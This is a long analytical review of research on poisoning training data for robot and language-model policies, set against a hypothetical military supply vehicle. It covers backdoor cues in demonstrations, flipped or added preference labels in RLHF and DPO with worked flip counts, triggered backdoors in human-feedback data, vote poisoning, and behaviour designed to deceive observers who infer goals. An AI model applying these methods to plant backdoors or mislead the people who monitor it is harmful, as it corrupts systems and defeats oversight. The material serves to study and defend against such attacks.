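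Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *State Backdoor*, used a robot arm's starting pose as the cue, because lighting, viewpoint and background make visual cues unreliable. They corrupted 10 per cent of the demonstrations, without access to the victim's model or its training, and tested five models on five tasks with a cheap physical arm. When the arm started in the chosen pose, the attack succeeded in 89 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 36 to 76 per cent for two attacks with visual cues on the same tasks. Success on ordinary tasks fell by less than four percentage points.

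The figures are high partly because the attacker only wanted the task to fail, in any way, and clean models already failed up to a fifth of the time. The attack also requires someone to set the arm's starting pose, and the researchers imagine a maintenance technician doing this. An enemy across the front line would not have that access to the supply vehicle.

Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) independently reproduced the starting-pose attack in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, with success rates of 74 and 86 per cent on two datasets. However, they poisoned twice as much of the data as the original study, and they judged success from movements predicted on recorded images instead of running a robot. Two other published attacks failed when only 2 per cent of the data was poisoned. The paper also shows a physical robot misbehaving, but the robot was following a script, so this is not evidence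 that a poisoned policy works on hardware.

Zhang and colleagues, funded by the US Air Force, provide more direct physical evidence about an attacker who can change only the data. They altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the total, and trained a policy that does not use language. They tested it on two tasks on each of two commercial industrial arms. When the cue, an ordinary workshop object, was in view, the arm dropped the item it was lifting in eight to ten trials out of ten. Without the cue, it completed its normal task in eight to ten out of ten. The samples are small, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

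In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) poisoned 1 per cent of the demonstrations, the lowest dose so far. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the robot completed the attacker's task in 86.4 per cent of runs with the cue and the user's task in 95.2 per cent of runs without it. Across four models and four groups of tasks, the attacker's success rate averaged 78.2 per cent.

An attacker who only slips false drives into an archive should expect weaker results. The researchers used the model's internals to refine the cue and controlled the training to keep clean records from outweighing the poisoned ones. Two earlier attacks that mixed false records into conventional training, including the one from *AttackVLA*, reached only 7.6 and 14.8 per cent at the same dose.

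The researchers also tested the attack with parts of their method removed. It succeeded in 20.4 per cent of runs with an unrefined cue and full control of the training, and in 68.8 per cent with the refined cue and more conventional training. Knowledge of the model therefore seems to have mattered more than control of the training, and an attacker could gain that knowledge because many base models are public. However, the more conventional training may not have matched exactly how an unsuspecting developer would treat the poisoned records.

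On a physical arm, the researchers used two false demonstrations for every 200 honest ones. The arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 trials and failed the user's task in 72, so disrupting the arm was easier than steering it. The weaker attacks in their simulations showed the same pattern, with the arm nearly always moving towards the attacker's object but often failing to release it or set it down properly. A vehicle may be more exposed than an arm, because a single wrong turn could lead it into an ambush.

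### From the laboratory to the field

Such a backdoor would work against the supply vehicle only if an opponent got corrupted records into the training data, the association survived any later training, and the cue appeared at the right moment. The experiments tested some of these conditions more thoroughly than others.

| Experiment | What the attacker controlled | Effect of later clean training | How the cue appeared | Physical robot |
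|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalra and colleagues | Data | Not reported | Software added it to the game's images | No |
| Li and colleagues | Data, with training length chosen to suit the attack | Not reported | Object in the scene and phrase in the instruction | Yes, an arm |
| Guo and colleagues | Data | Not reported | Researchers set the starting pose | Yes, an arm |
| Zhang and colleagues | Data | Attack still worked in 3 or 4 of 5 trials | Object in the workspace | Yes, two arms |
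| Huang and colleagues | Data, model and training | Attack success fell from 86 to 73 per cent, in simulation | Object in the scene | Yes, an arm |

The researchers edited their own datasets and did not have to get past a reviewer or break into an archive, so their results do not show how hard it would be to place false records in a military collection. All the physical results in the table also depend on recorded actions that are wrong. Someone who watched five recordings of an arm dropping a screw would probably notice. Wrong actions may be harder to notice in driving, since a left turn at a fork does not look like a mistake to a reviewer who does not know the route. The clean-label version is harder to spot, but it was shown to work only in a game with a simulated driver, which does not establish that it would work on a real vehicle.

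Later training can erase a backdoor. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Inject Once Survive Later*, poisoned base models and then fine-tuned them on clean demonstrations of new tasks, as a customer would. Ordinary data poisoning retained an attack success rate of 7.8 per cent in simulation. *BadVLA* (2025), an attack that also requires control of the training procedure, retained 31.7 per cent. The researchers' own attack, which places the backdoor in parts of the network that fine-tuning barely changes, retained 95.3 per cent, but it assumes the attacker fully controls the base model before release.

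Zhou and colleagues report a success rate of 79.8 per cent for their attack on a physical robot arm. This figure is the relative drop in the robot's performance. The robot completed only 28 per cent of its tasks without the cue and about 5 per cent with it.

The small amounts of extra clean training that Zhang and colleagues applied did much less to remove their backdoor, probably because light retraining on the same task changes less of the network than adapting a model to new tasks. If an attacker corrupts the last batch of demonstrations, no later training follows that could remove the backdoor. If an army keeps its recordings of old drives and retrains the supply vehicle from scratch on all of them every month, the false records will teach the same association each time.

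The cue is harder to control outdoors than in a game. In *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied a small wheeled robot that steered using a camera and a laser scanner. It resembles the supply vehicle more than a robot arm does, although its policy was trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, not from demonstrations. Printed patches on the floor served as cues. Three earlier attacks succeeded in only 21 to 57 per cent of trials on the physical robot. The researchers attribute this mainly to the laser readings, which an attacker cannot control and which differ from run to run even when the same patch is in view of the camera.

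A method that allowed for this variation reached 83.5 per cent. The robot still completed 89 per cent of its ordinary runs, compared with 91 per cent with a clean policy. But the researchers developed the cue together with the policy, which an outsider who only supplies data could not do.

The opponent must also show the cue when an error would do serious damage. In the racing game, the attacker could read the policy's output at every step and insert the mark in the image at will. An enemy in the field could normally do neither, but might not need to, since an object fixed near a bridge or a sharp bend is in view where a wrong action does the most damage. However, a fixed object will also appear in any later demonstrations recorded on that route. If the drivers behave normally, these records pair the cue with correct actions and weaken its association with the wrong action the next time the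 policy is trained.

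## What happens when preference labels are tampered with?

Unlike a false demonstration, which gives the policy a wrong action to copy, a false preference label records only a wrong judgement. It affects the policy by changing how strongly training favours one behaviour over another. The size of that change depends mostly on how many untampered labels apply to the same choice.

### Counting labels at a checkpoint

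Suppose the supply vehicle meets a checkpoint that does not appear on its map. It can stop and ask for instructions, or it can drive on. The army collects 100 comparisons of these two behaviours, each from a different rater, and 80 raters prefer "stop and ask". Under the Bradley-Terry model, the rewards that best fit this split differ by

r(stop and ask) − r(drive on) = ln(80/20) ≈ 1.39

If an attacker flips 30 of those 80 labels, the split becomes 50 to 50 and the gap falls to zero. One more flip gives "drive on" the higher reward.

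The policy does not change at the same rate as the reward. In RLHF, the effect of a reward gap on the policy depends on the gap divided by β, the strength of the penalty for straying from the reference policy. If the reference policy stops half the time, the best new policy stops with probability σ(gap/β). With β = 0.1, the figures are:

| Labels flipped | Split | Reward gap | Chance that the vehicle stops |
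|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 to 20 | 1.39 | over 99.99 per cent |
| 20 | 60 to 40 | 0.41 | 98 per cent |
| 30 | 50 to 50 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| 40 | 40 to 60 | −0.41 | 2 per cent |

The first 20 flips remove about 70 per cent of the reward gap but hardly change the driving behaviour. The next 20 almost reverse that behaviour. Test drives might therefore reveal nothing until the attack has nearly succeeded. An inspector who examined the reward model would be more likely to notice the attack, if they had an earlier version to compare it with.

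Flipping 30 of 100 labels would be hard for an attacker, but many situations will have far fewer labels. Suppose only five comparisons cover a flooded crossing where somebody is waving from the far bank, and they split 4 to 1 in favour of stopping. The reward gap is again 1.39. Two flips change the split to 2 to 3 and the gap to ln(2/3), or about −0.41, so the vehicle would usually drive on. One dishonest rater who had judged two of the five comparisons could do this.

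This arithmetic treats each choice separately. A real reward model generalizes across situations, so honest labels from other checkpoints might keep the reward for stopping high even where local labels are false. False labels at one checkpoint could also distort the rewards at the others.

### What one flip does to training

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse label flips in a policy that covers many situations at once. They study DPO on a fixed set of labels and assume a log-linear policy:

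π(a|s) ∝ exp(θ · ψ(s,a))

Here ψ(s,a) is a list of numbers, called features, that describes action a in situation s, and θ is a list of weights. Training adjusts these weights to minimise a loss, which measures how badly the policy fits the labels. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training converges where the gradient is zero.

The main result is that flipping a label changes the gradient by a fixed vector, whatever the current policy is:

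change in gradient = β [ψ(s, preferred action) − ψ(s, rejected action)]

Let p be the probability that the current policy implies for the honest label. The honest label pulls the weights towards the preferred action in proportion to 1 − p, because the policy learns less from a label it already predicts well. The flipped label pulls the opposite way in proportion to p. Replacing the honest label with the flipped one therefore changes the total pull in proportion to (1 − p) + p = 1, which does not depend on p.

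This makes it possible to calculate the least an attacker must do. Suppose the attacker wants training to settle at a particular set of weights, and let g be the gradient of the clean loss at those weights. Since g is not zero, training on honest labels would not settle there. The flips have to cancel g. Yang and colleagues assume that each feature list has a length of at most 1, so two lists differ by at most 2 and one flip moves the gradient by at most 2β. It follows that

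number of flips ≥ ‖g‖ / (2β)

where ‖g‖ is the length of g. With β = 0.1 and ‖g‖ = 3, the attacker needs at least 15 flips.

In the checkpoint example, the formula gives the same answer as simple counting. Suppose the features of stopping and driving on differ as much as the assumption allows, and the attacker wants a policy that is indifferent between them, like the reference policy. Each honest label then contributes 0.1 to the gradient. Eighty labels contribute in one direction and 20 in the other, so ‖g‖ is 6 and the minimum is 30 flips.

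The figure of 15 is therefore specific to this example, not a general property of DPO. The loss sums over all comparisons, so ten times as many labels of the same kind would make both g and the minimum about ten times as large. Yang and colleagues point out that a smaller β weakens each flip. But β also scales the honest labels' contribution to g, so much of its effect on the minimum cancels out.

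The minimum is also optimistic from the attacker's point of view, because it assumes that every flip pushes the gradient in exactly the right direction. The paper gives a stricter test that takes direction into account. An attack with K flips is impossible if

‖g‖² > B² [K + μK(K − 1)]

where B is the length of the largest shift that one flip can cause. The number μ measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for shifts at right angles to 1 for parallel ones. With ‖g‖ = 3 and B = 0.2, parallel shifts again give a minimum of 15 flips, but shifts at right angles raise it to 225. A varied set of comparisons is thus harder to corrupt than the same number of near-duplicates. For the supply vehicle, this would be a reason to collect comparisons at many checkpoints instead of hundreds at one.

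Passing this test does not guarantee that an attack exists. Deciding whether any set of flips would produce the desired policy is computationally hard in general. Yang and colleagues proposed two algorithms for selecting flips, the Binary-Aware Lattice Attack and the Binary Matching Pursuit Attack, and tested them on people's choices between written answers. In one test with 50 comparisons, they chose seven flips, calculated the effect on training, and gave the algorithms only that effect as a target. Both algorithms found all seven flips. Retraining on the flipped labels produced a policy about 19 times further from the clean policy than from the target. However, the researchers knew a solution existed because they had built the target from known flips. An attacker who starts with a policy of their own choosing would not know whether any set of flips could produce it.

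The theory assumes that the attacker knows the features and that the policy is log-linear, which excludes most of what a modern vehicle would use. With a neural network, the effect of a flip depends on the current weights, and cancelling the gradient at the desired weights no longer ensures that training will end there. In two-stage RLHF, the shift from each flip stays fixed if the reward is a weighted sum of features, but it applies only to the reward model, and the policy's behaviour depends on the reinforcement learning that follows. The theory explains why flips add up, but it cannot be used to predict how many would corrupt a policy that steers by camera.

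### Adding comparisons instead of changing them

To flip labels, an attacker needs access to other people's judgements. Someone with an ordinary rater's account may only be able to add comparisons, which at the checkpoint would take twice as many records. A flip removes an honest label as well as adding a false one, whereas an added comparison leaves all 80 honest labels in place, so the attacker needs 60 additions to reach a tie. If the army had collected 1,000 comparisons with the same split, the attacker would need 600.

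Nika and colleagues studied added comparisons in a more general setting. They assume the attacker knows the environment completely and can construct a pair of behaviours with any desired difference in features. For both RLHF and DPO, they prove that a certain number of additions is enough to produce the attacker's target policy, and this number grows roughly in proportion to the existing data. Yang and colleagues overstate the result when they describe this number as what an attacker needs, since a more efficient attack might use fewer.

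For the number an attacker cannot do without, Nika and colleagues prove a separate bound for DPO. Ignoring the attacker's tolerance for error, it has the form

added comparisons ≥ C · d² − n

where d is the distance between the weights of the target policy and those of the reference policy, n is the number of existing comparisons, and C depends on the training settings. This minimum falls as honest data accumulate, presumably because in the best case for the attacker the existing records already favour the target. Once n is large enough, the bound drops below zero and rules nothing out. The theory therefore does not prove that a large honest dataset protects a policy in general, although in the checkpoint example it does.

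The paper also compares DPO with RLHF for single decisions. DPO requires more additions relative to RLHF as the target gets further from the reference policy, because DPO tends to stay closer to the reference. If the supply vehicle's reference policy nearly always stopped at checkpoints, a policy of driving through them would be a distant target, and DPO might offer some protection. But this comparison uses the same bound, so it becomes uninformative when there is plenty of honest data.

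### Flipped labels in simulated control tasks

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*, tested flipped preference labels in the setting closest to an autonomous vehicle, using simulated bodies that move under physical forces and Atari games with image input. They also tested a recommendation system and a seven-billion-parameter language model. In each case the attacker could flip a limited number of labels but could not change the behaviours people had compared.

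The attacker aimed either to promote chosen behaviours, by raising their reward above that of the alternatives, or to demote them, by lowering it. For the supply vehicle, an opponent might promote the river road or demote stopping to ask. In many cases, the best attacks succeeded almost every time with 1 to 10 per cent of the labels flipped. For the language model, flipping 0.3 per cent was enough. Success varied considerably between domains, and even between simulated environments, so these figures are not a reliable estimate for a new machine.

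An attack counted as successful here if the reward model ranked the chosen behaviours as the attacker wanted. Wu and colleagues also showed a significant effect on the language model's final policy. A corrupted reward would not necessarily corrupt a vehicle's driving, since reinforcement learning may not find the behaviour that the false reward favours.

Tampering could take little labour. Christiano and colleagues needed at most five hours of judgements, and 1 per cent of that is three minutes. But a rater could not simply lie for three minutes and expect the same result, because Wu and colleagues carefully chose which labels to flip. Some of their attackers knew the whole dataset and the design of the reward model, while others knew less.

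Wu and colleagues also explain why a reviewer may miss false labels. Preferences are subjective, so there is often no correct answer to check a label against, and a false one can look like an unusual opinion. Wu and colleagues had in mind anonymous raters recruited online, whom an attacker could impersonate or bribe. An army would know who its raters were, which should make impersonation harder, but it might have only a handful, and each would then supply a larger share of the labels. An honest rater who had watched a staged event could submit the same misleading labels as an attacker.

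Several defences against other kinds of poisoning had limited effect on these attacks. More recent work, such as *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), deals with label flips directly.

### Why the choice of labels matters

The number of flips is a poor guide to the damage. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained reward models for language models on about 102,000 pairs of answers, labelled mainly for safety. They flipped between 0.5 and 5 per cent of the labels, either at random or with the help of a tool that shows which internal features of a reward model relate to safety. They then measured how well newly trained reward models judged safety and ordinary conversation. The scores for the smaller of their two models, out of 100, were:

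| Labels flipped | Safety, random flips | Safety, targeted flips | Conversation, targeted flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| 0.5 per cent | 93.2 | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| 1 per cent | 91.9 | 79.7 | 89.1 |
| 2.5 per cent | 92.0 | 78.1 | 87.7 |
| 5 per cent | 92.8 | 71.8 | 91.3 |

Flipping about 500 targeted preference labels harmed the safety score more than flipping 5,000 at random. The targeted flips widened the gap between the safety score and a perfect score from 7.7 points to 16.9, but hardly changed the conversation score. The larger model, with three billion parameters, showed the same pattern, and its safety score fell from 94.9 to 75.1 when the researchers flipped 5 per cent of the labels.

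A cruder way of choosing labels, based only on the reward model's scores, also damaged safety. But at 5 per cent it cut the smaller model's conversation score to 57.5, which a developer would probably notice. In a vehicle, the equivalent of the subtler attack would be a reward model that still ranked ordinary driving correctly but ranked behaviour around people incorrectly.

The targeted attack needs access to the whole dataset and to a reward model trained on it. An insider or an intruder might have both, but a rater who sees only their own clips would not. The random flips are closer to what careless raters produce, and they had little effect on safety. A dishonest rater would probably fall between the two, because they could lie consistently about one kind of situation but could not search everyone else's labels for the most influential ones. Shi and colleagues did not train policies with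 the corrupted reward models, so the experiment does not show how much of the damage would reach a finished system.

The researchers also used the same tool to remove the 4 per cent of pairs that contributed least to safety, and the smaller model's safety score rose to 94.2. The original data contained no planted flips, so the improvement suggests that ordinary labelling noise was already making the model somewhat less safe.

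Vetting raters does not help if someone changes their labels afterwards. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes a malicious training platform that finds comparisons about a chosen topic and reverses some or all of their labels before fitting the reward model. The raters in this scenario are honest, and the developer who supplied the data may still have a clean copy. A defence ministry that trained its vehicles with an outside company's software would have to trust that software as much as it trusted its raters.

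### Backdoors in preference data

Tampered preference labels can also plant a backdoor. Rando and Tramèr (2023) gave an early demonstration in language models in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. They took a public dataset of about 42,500 judgements of which of two chatbot answers was less harmful. In a small share of the records, they added a secret word to the user's request and reversed the label, so that the harmful answer counted as the better one.

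The reward model was easy to corrupt. Altering 0.5 per cent of the records, or 212 conversations, reduced its accuracy on requests containing the secret word from 73 to 43 per cent in the smaller of two models, which means it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On requests without the word, accuracy was 74.5 per cent, slightly higher than before the attack, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the tampering.

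The finished chatbot was harder to corrupt. Its behaviour changed only when Rando and Tramèr altered about 5 per cent of the records, roughly 2,100 conversations. The attacker does not control the reinforcement learning stage, where the chatbot must produce harmful answers to requests with the secret word before it can learn that they earn a high reward. Altering more records helps the attacker because it gives the chatbot more requests with the secret word to train on and makes the reward model favour harmful answers by a wider margin.

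Rando and Tramèr thought altering 5 per cent of the records might be impractical, and suggested that RLHF might resist small amounts of poisoning because it already has to cope with raters who disagree. But 3 per cent was enough when training went through the data twice, or when all the altered records concerned a single topic, murder. The narrower attack worked well on that topic and spread little to others. An opponent who wanted the supply vehicle to misbehave at one kind of checkpoint would not need the effect to spread. In a military dataset of a few thousand comparisons, 5 per cent would be a few hundred labels, which one or two dishonest raters could supply.

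The experiment assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the same requests appeared in both stages of training. For the vehicle, the second assumption would mean practising in the same scenes that raters had judged, with the attacker's cue still in view. If developers had it practise in new scenes, the vehicle might never encounter the cue there, and the backdoor would be less likely to reach the policy.

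Later work casts doubt on a fixed threshold of 5 per cent. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared a range of language models and found a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect of the attack. This suggests that damage increases gradually, with no safe level of poisoning. Larger models were not always more resistant. The effect also carried over to some triggers absent from the poisoned data, so removing one known cue from the records might not remove the backdoor.

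### When any user can vote

Companies that run chatbots often collect upvotes and downvotes from users and retrain a shared model on them. In *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues examined what one dishonest user could do with these votes. The user could write prompts and vote on the answers, but could not write the answers and had no access to the training system. The attacker therefore had to get the model to produce a false statement some of the time, then upvote it. Retraining on those votes would change the model for everyone who used it.

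The researchers simulated this with a seven-billion-parameter model and 2,000 training examples, a tenth of them from the attacker. Most of the experiments used Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from individual votes without needing comparisons. Before the attack, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5 per cent of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51 or 65 per cent, depending on the form of the attack. Its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

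With false financial news, the rate rose from 34 to about 81 per cent. It was still 73 per cent when the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 ordinary ones. Across these tests, the number of false votes mattered more than their share of the data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that most ordinary feedback is about unrelated matters, so it does little to cancel a consistent set of false votes. In the checkpoint example, by contrast, every honest label concerned the same choice as the false ones.

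The attack was much weaker in most tests with open questions. When the researchers asked what the invented animal was, the model went back to what it had learned before. In a preliminary test, only 16 per cent of its answers were false even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned. The exception was insecure code, which the model wrote in 60 per cent of open tasks after the standard attack. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it can already do than to teach it something that contradicts its existing knowledge.

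Changing the training method to DPO also weakened the attack on the invented animal, to 11 per cent in multiple-choice questions and 5 per cent in open ones. These effects are several times smaller than the earlier ones, although the paper calls them comparable. The attack is therefore not confined to KTO, but its strength can depend heavily on the training method.

No one has tested this attack on a robot. If an army let soldiers approve or disapprove of its supply vehicles' behaviour and retrained the whole fleet on their votes, someone with a stolen terminal could try something similar. The attacker could approve only behaviour that a vehicle had actually shown. For example, if vehicles sometimes crept past a checkpoint without stopping, false votes might make this common throughout the fleet.

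## Can an opponent mislead a learning machine just by how it behaves?

Armies also learn by watching the enemy. Suppose a drone films enemy supply convoys for a month. Analysts can apply inverse reinforcement learning to the footage to estimate what the enemy commander values and predict where the next convoy will go. The commander can interfere with this without touching the footage or the software, because the method estimates goals from how often each situation and action occurs, which the commander controls.

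### Eighty empty convoys

Suppose the drone records 90 convoys going to depot A and 10 to depot B. Under a simple maximum-entropy model, the chance that a convoy goes to A is

P(A) = exp(v(A)) / [exp(v(A)) + exp(v(B))]

where v(A) and v(B) are the values the commander places on supplying each depot. The values that best fit the footage differ by

v(A) − v(B) = ln(90/10) = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

The commander now starts sending empty lorries to B. The trips are real and the analysts count them correctly, but the estimate changes:

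| Empty convoys to B | Convoys seen, A to B | Inferred value gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 to 10 | 2.2 |
| 30 | 90 to 40 | 0.8 |
| 80 | 90 to 90 | 0 |
| 800 | 90 to 810 | −2.2 |

Eighty wasted trips are enough to hide the preference for A. It would take 800 to make B appear more valuable by the same margin, so causing confusion is much easier than planting the opposite belief.

The commander could get the same 50–50 split by diverting 40 real convoys from A to B. Each diverted convoy has the effect of two empty ones, just as a flipped preference label had the effect of two added ones. But depot A would go without 40 loads.

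The number of empty convoys the commander has to send also depends on how many of them the drone films. If it films one convoy in ten at random, the commander has to send about 800 to get 80 on film. A commander who knows when the drone is overhead can send only 80.

Random behaviour is a poor substitute for deception here. If the commander randomises more, moving the split from 90–10 to 60–40, the gap falls to about 0.4 but A still ranks higher. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*. They analyse a machine that acts as randomly as it can while still earning a set minimum reward, which is the behaviour maximum-entropy inference assumes. Unless the behaviour is completely random, an observer who sees enough of it recovers a reward that ranks all policies in the true order. In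 simulation, ten recorded runs were enough for the observer to derive a nearly optimal policy.

Their alternative gives the machine a second, false reward for staying away from the best routes. The machine earns as much of this as it can while meeting its minimum of real reward, so it visits a mixture of valuable and worthless places. On three test problems, the correlation between the true reward and the reward the observer inferred averaged 0.30, 0.03 and 0.05. The observer therefore learned little, but was not led to believe the opposite of the truth. An older method, which adds noise to the machine's estimates of value, did almost as well, with 0.31, 0.09 and 0.11. The new method's clearer advantage is that its user can set the minimum reward in advance.

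### Choosing what the observer will believe

Kim and colleagues distinguish three kinds of deception. Diversionary deception leads the observer to any false conclusion about the system's goals. Targeted deception leads the observer to a particular false conclusion, and equivocal deception makes a real goal and a false one seem equally likely.

All three work by changing x(s,a), which is how often the system takes action a in situation s, with later steps counting for less. Let x* stand for these frequencies under the best honest policy. For diversionary deception, the system chooses the frequencies that maximise

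Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) + w Σ [x(s,a) − x*(s,a)]²

The first sum is the real reward. The second is a bonus for behaving differently from the honest policy, and w sets its weight. Targeted deception replaces the bonus with a penalty for deviating from frequencies that would suggest the false goal. Equivocal deception penalises any difference between the time spent at real goals and at decoys.

The same formula limits what diversionary deception can cost. The honest policy was always available and would have earned no bonus. If the system prefers a deceptive policy, the bonus must at least make up for the reward it gave up:

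lost reward ≤ w Σ [x(s,a) − x*(s,a)]²

The frequencies are bounded, so the right-hand side has a maximum proportional to w. Kim and colleagues derive similar limits for the other two kinds. A commander who could accept a 5 per cent loss could use such a limit to choose w.

They tested the idea in a simulated network of five computers, some real and the rest decoys. At each step, every computer could wait, defend itself or reset. An observer watched 500 runs of 500 steps, inferred the rewards and attacked the computer that seemed most important. Without deception, it picked a real computer in at least 99 of 100 trials. The next table gives results for the set-up with one real computer and an observer that used a neural network to infer rewards. The last column covers two set-ups for each kind of deception.

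| Deception | Attacks on the real computer, out of 100 | Share of achievable reward kept |
|---|---|---|
| Diversionary | 0 | 98.0 to 99.1 per cent |
| Targeted | 0 (all 100 hit the chosen decoy) | 99.9 per cent or more |
| Equivocal | 36 | over 99.9 per cent |

The actual losses were far below the theoretical limit. In one set-up, the limit for diversionary deception guaranteed about two-thirds of the reward, but the system kept at least 98 per cent. Putting more weight on deception did not always help. When the researchers raised this weight, w, from 0.4 to 0.9, the observer found the real computer in 42 trials out of 100, probably because a system that only tries to be different does not aim for any particular false belief.

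The same policies also deceived observers who used standard maximum-entropy inference and observers who used apprenticeship learning, which searches for a reward whose best policy has the same average features as the observed behaviour.

Deception probably required so little sacrifice partly because the researchers set a decoy's rewards and costs at 1 per cent of a real computer's, so it could behave oddly and lose almost nothing. An empty convoy, by contrast, uses nearly as much fuel as a full one, occupies the same drivers and can be ambushed on the same road.

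### A radar that hides its aims

A more directly military version of this deception involves cognitive radar, which adjusts its signals and divides its time among targets according to what they do. Each adjustment reveals something about the radar's priorities. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, Krishnamurthy (2025) explains how an opponent could exploit this. The opponent flies several drones in planned manoeuvres and records how much time the radar gives each one. The manoeuvres act like prices because they change how much of the radar's limited budget it takes to watch each drone. If the radar chose one division of its time when another was also within its budget, the first presumably ranks at least as high in its priorities.

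Afriat's theorem, published in economics in 1967 to analyse what shoppers buy, turns these comparisons into a test. A single set of priorities can explain all the radar's choices if, and only if, there are numbers u and positive numbers λ such that, for every pair of rounds j and k,

u_j ≤ u_k + λ_k p_k · (b_j − b_k)

Here b_k is the radar's division of time in round k, p_k the prices, u_k the value of that choice to the radar, and λ_k the value of a slightly larger budget. Many different priorities usually pass the test. An opponent who wants a single answer can take one from the middle of the set and use it to predict the radar's next response and jam the radar.

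The radar's countermove is inverse-inverse reinforcement learning, in which it deliberately chooses slightly worse responses so that the opponent reconstructs its strategy badly. In Krishnamurthy's formulation, the radar looks for the responses that sacrifice the least performance, subject to

margin after masking ≤ (1 − η) × original margin

The margin measures how far the radar's true priorities are from failing Afriat's test, and η sets the amount of masking. At η = 0 the radar behaves normally, and at η = 1 its true priorities only just pass. They then lie at the edge of the set of priorities that pass, so an opponent who looks in the middle will not find them. The problem is non-convex, so software may find a good set of responses but not necessarily the best one.

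In simulations of 50 rounds, Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry found in *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022) that a radar could largely hide its priorities with small losses in performance. The size of the loss depended on the radar's goals, and one set of priorities required changes about a tenth as large as another. When the opponent's measurements were noisy, the radar instead tried to make a statistical test misclassify it as having no consistent priorities. At the extreme, the radar would respond the same way whatever the drones did, which would reveal nothing about its priorities but would also mean it had stopped adapting.

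If a radar's aim is already obvious, an opponent may want to know its limits. Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry (2022), in *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, simulated an opponent that knew a radar was seeking the clearest possible signal and tried to work out the radar's power budget. The radar hid the budget by deliberately departing from it, and more masking required a larger departure.

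Lockheed Martin and the US Army helped fund both of these 2022 papers, but the results come from mathematics and simulation. Both papers also assume that the radar knows the opponent's inference method and that the opponent does not suspect masking. Masking achieves less than targeted deception because it makes the truth hard to identify but does not lead the opponent to a chosen false conclusion.

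### Hiding a destination

Research on deceptive planning studies the narrower question of how a traveller can hide its destination for as long as possible. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, compared two methods. One chooses moves that keep several destinations plausible and drops each decoy once it stops being credible. The other mixes in moves that make no sense for any destination. The second method hid the destination better, but some of its paths were more than four times as long as the direct route.

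With both methods, the true destination became clearer as the journey went on. A convoy that zigzags towards depot A still arrives there, so the finished record shows the right destination. Deception on a single journey therefore threatens prediction much more than learning, because analysts setting an ambush need to know the destination before the convoy arrives, while those building a training set can wait for the finished record.

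An observer that sees repeated journeys can learn to recognise the deception. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, simulated 400 journeys on a grid with five possible destinations. The observer saw roughly the first half of each journey and guessed the destination. It then received the full path and the true destination, and updated its model. Fixed methods of deception worked well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest journeys, but their effect wore off. If a convoy always takes the same detour on its way to depot A, the detour becomes a sign that it is going to A.

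A traveller that adjusted its behaviour after every journey also became less able to deceive the observer, because it was always responding to what the observer had already learned. The researchers' adaptive method instead estimated how the observer would learn from the next few journeys. It kept the observer's confidence in the true destination lower than any other method did throughout the 400 journeys, though its paths were slightly longer. In another test, pirates used the observer's guesses to chase the traveller. As the observer improved, the pirates caught the traveller more often whichever method it used, but the increase was slowest with the adaptive method.

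After each journey, the traveller in this experiment learned the probability the observer had given to each destination. An enemy would not share that information, although a commander might infer some of it from where the enemy had set ambushes.

The observer received the right answer every time, but such feedback would not help against empty convoys. They really do go to depot B, so a record of destinations contains no error to correct. The analysts misjudge why the convoys went there, and they would need to know what the lorries were carrying to discover their mistake.

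### Observers who expect deception

These studies often simplify the problem by using an observer who takes behaviour at face value. Kim and colleagues leave for future work the case of observers who expect deception and react to it, and Pattanayak and colleagues do the same for an opponent who knows that the radar is masking its strategy. The observer that Cao and colleagues built comes closer to these cases because it learns from its mistakes, but it does not account for the possibility that somebody is trying to deceive it.

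Two older experiments tested observers who had been warned. Liu and colleagues showed partial paths to 69 people and told them that the traveller might be hiding its destination. The deceptive paths misled them even when they had seen three-quarters of the route. After a quarter of the route, their guesses were close to random. The warning may also have made some guesses worse, because early in the journey people tended to favour the wrong destination even when the traveller was honest. The researchers suspect that people mistook honest moves for tricks. However, trained analysts might do better, because the participants were online workers paid four dollars for the task, and they were worse than a simple algorithm at reading honest paths too.

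Chirra and colleagues tested two algorithms for an observer who knows that some of the behaviour is false. Both divide the places the machine visits into clusters and try to infer the reward from only one cluster. The first algorithm picks the cluster at random, and the second picks the most visited. Both did worse than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, which uses all the behaviour. Both strategies are crude, so their failure does not rule out a better one.

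A standard model of the observer helps to explain why suspicion has a price. *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, a 2025 paper on deceptive path planning, assumes that the observer expects travellers to take roughly the cheapest route, and uses a number α for the amount of inefficiency the observer expects. In simplified form,

P(route | destination) ∝ exp(−extra cost / α)

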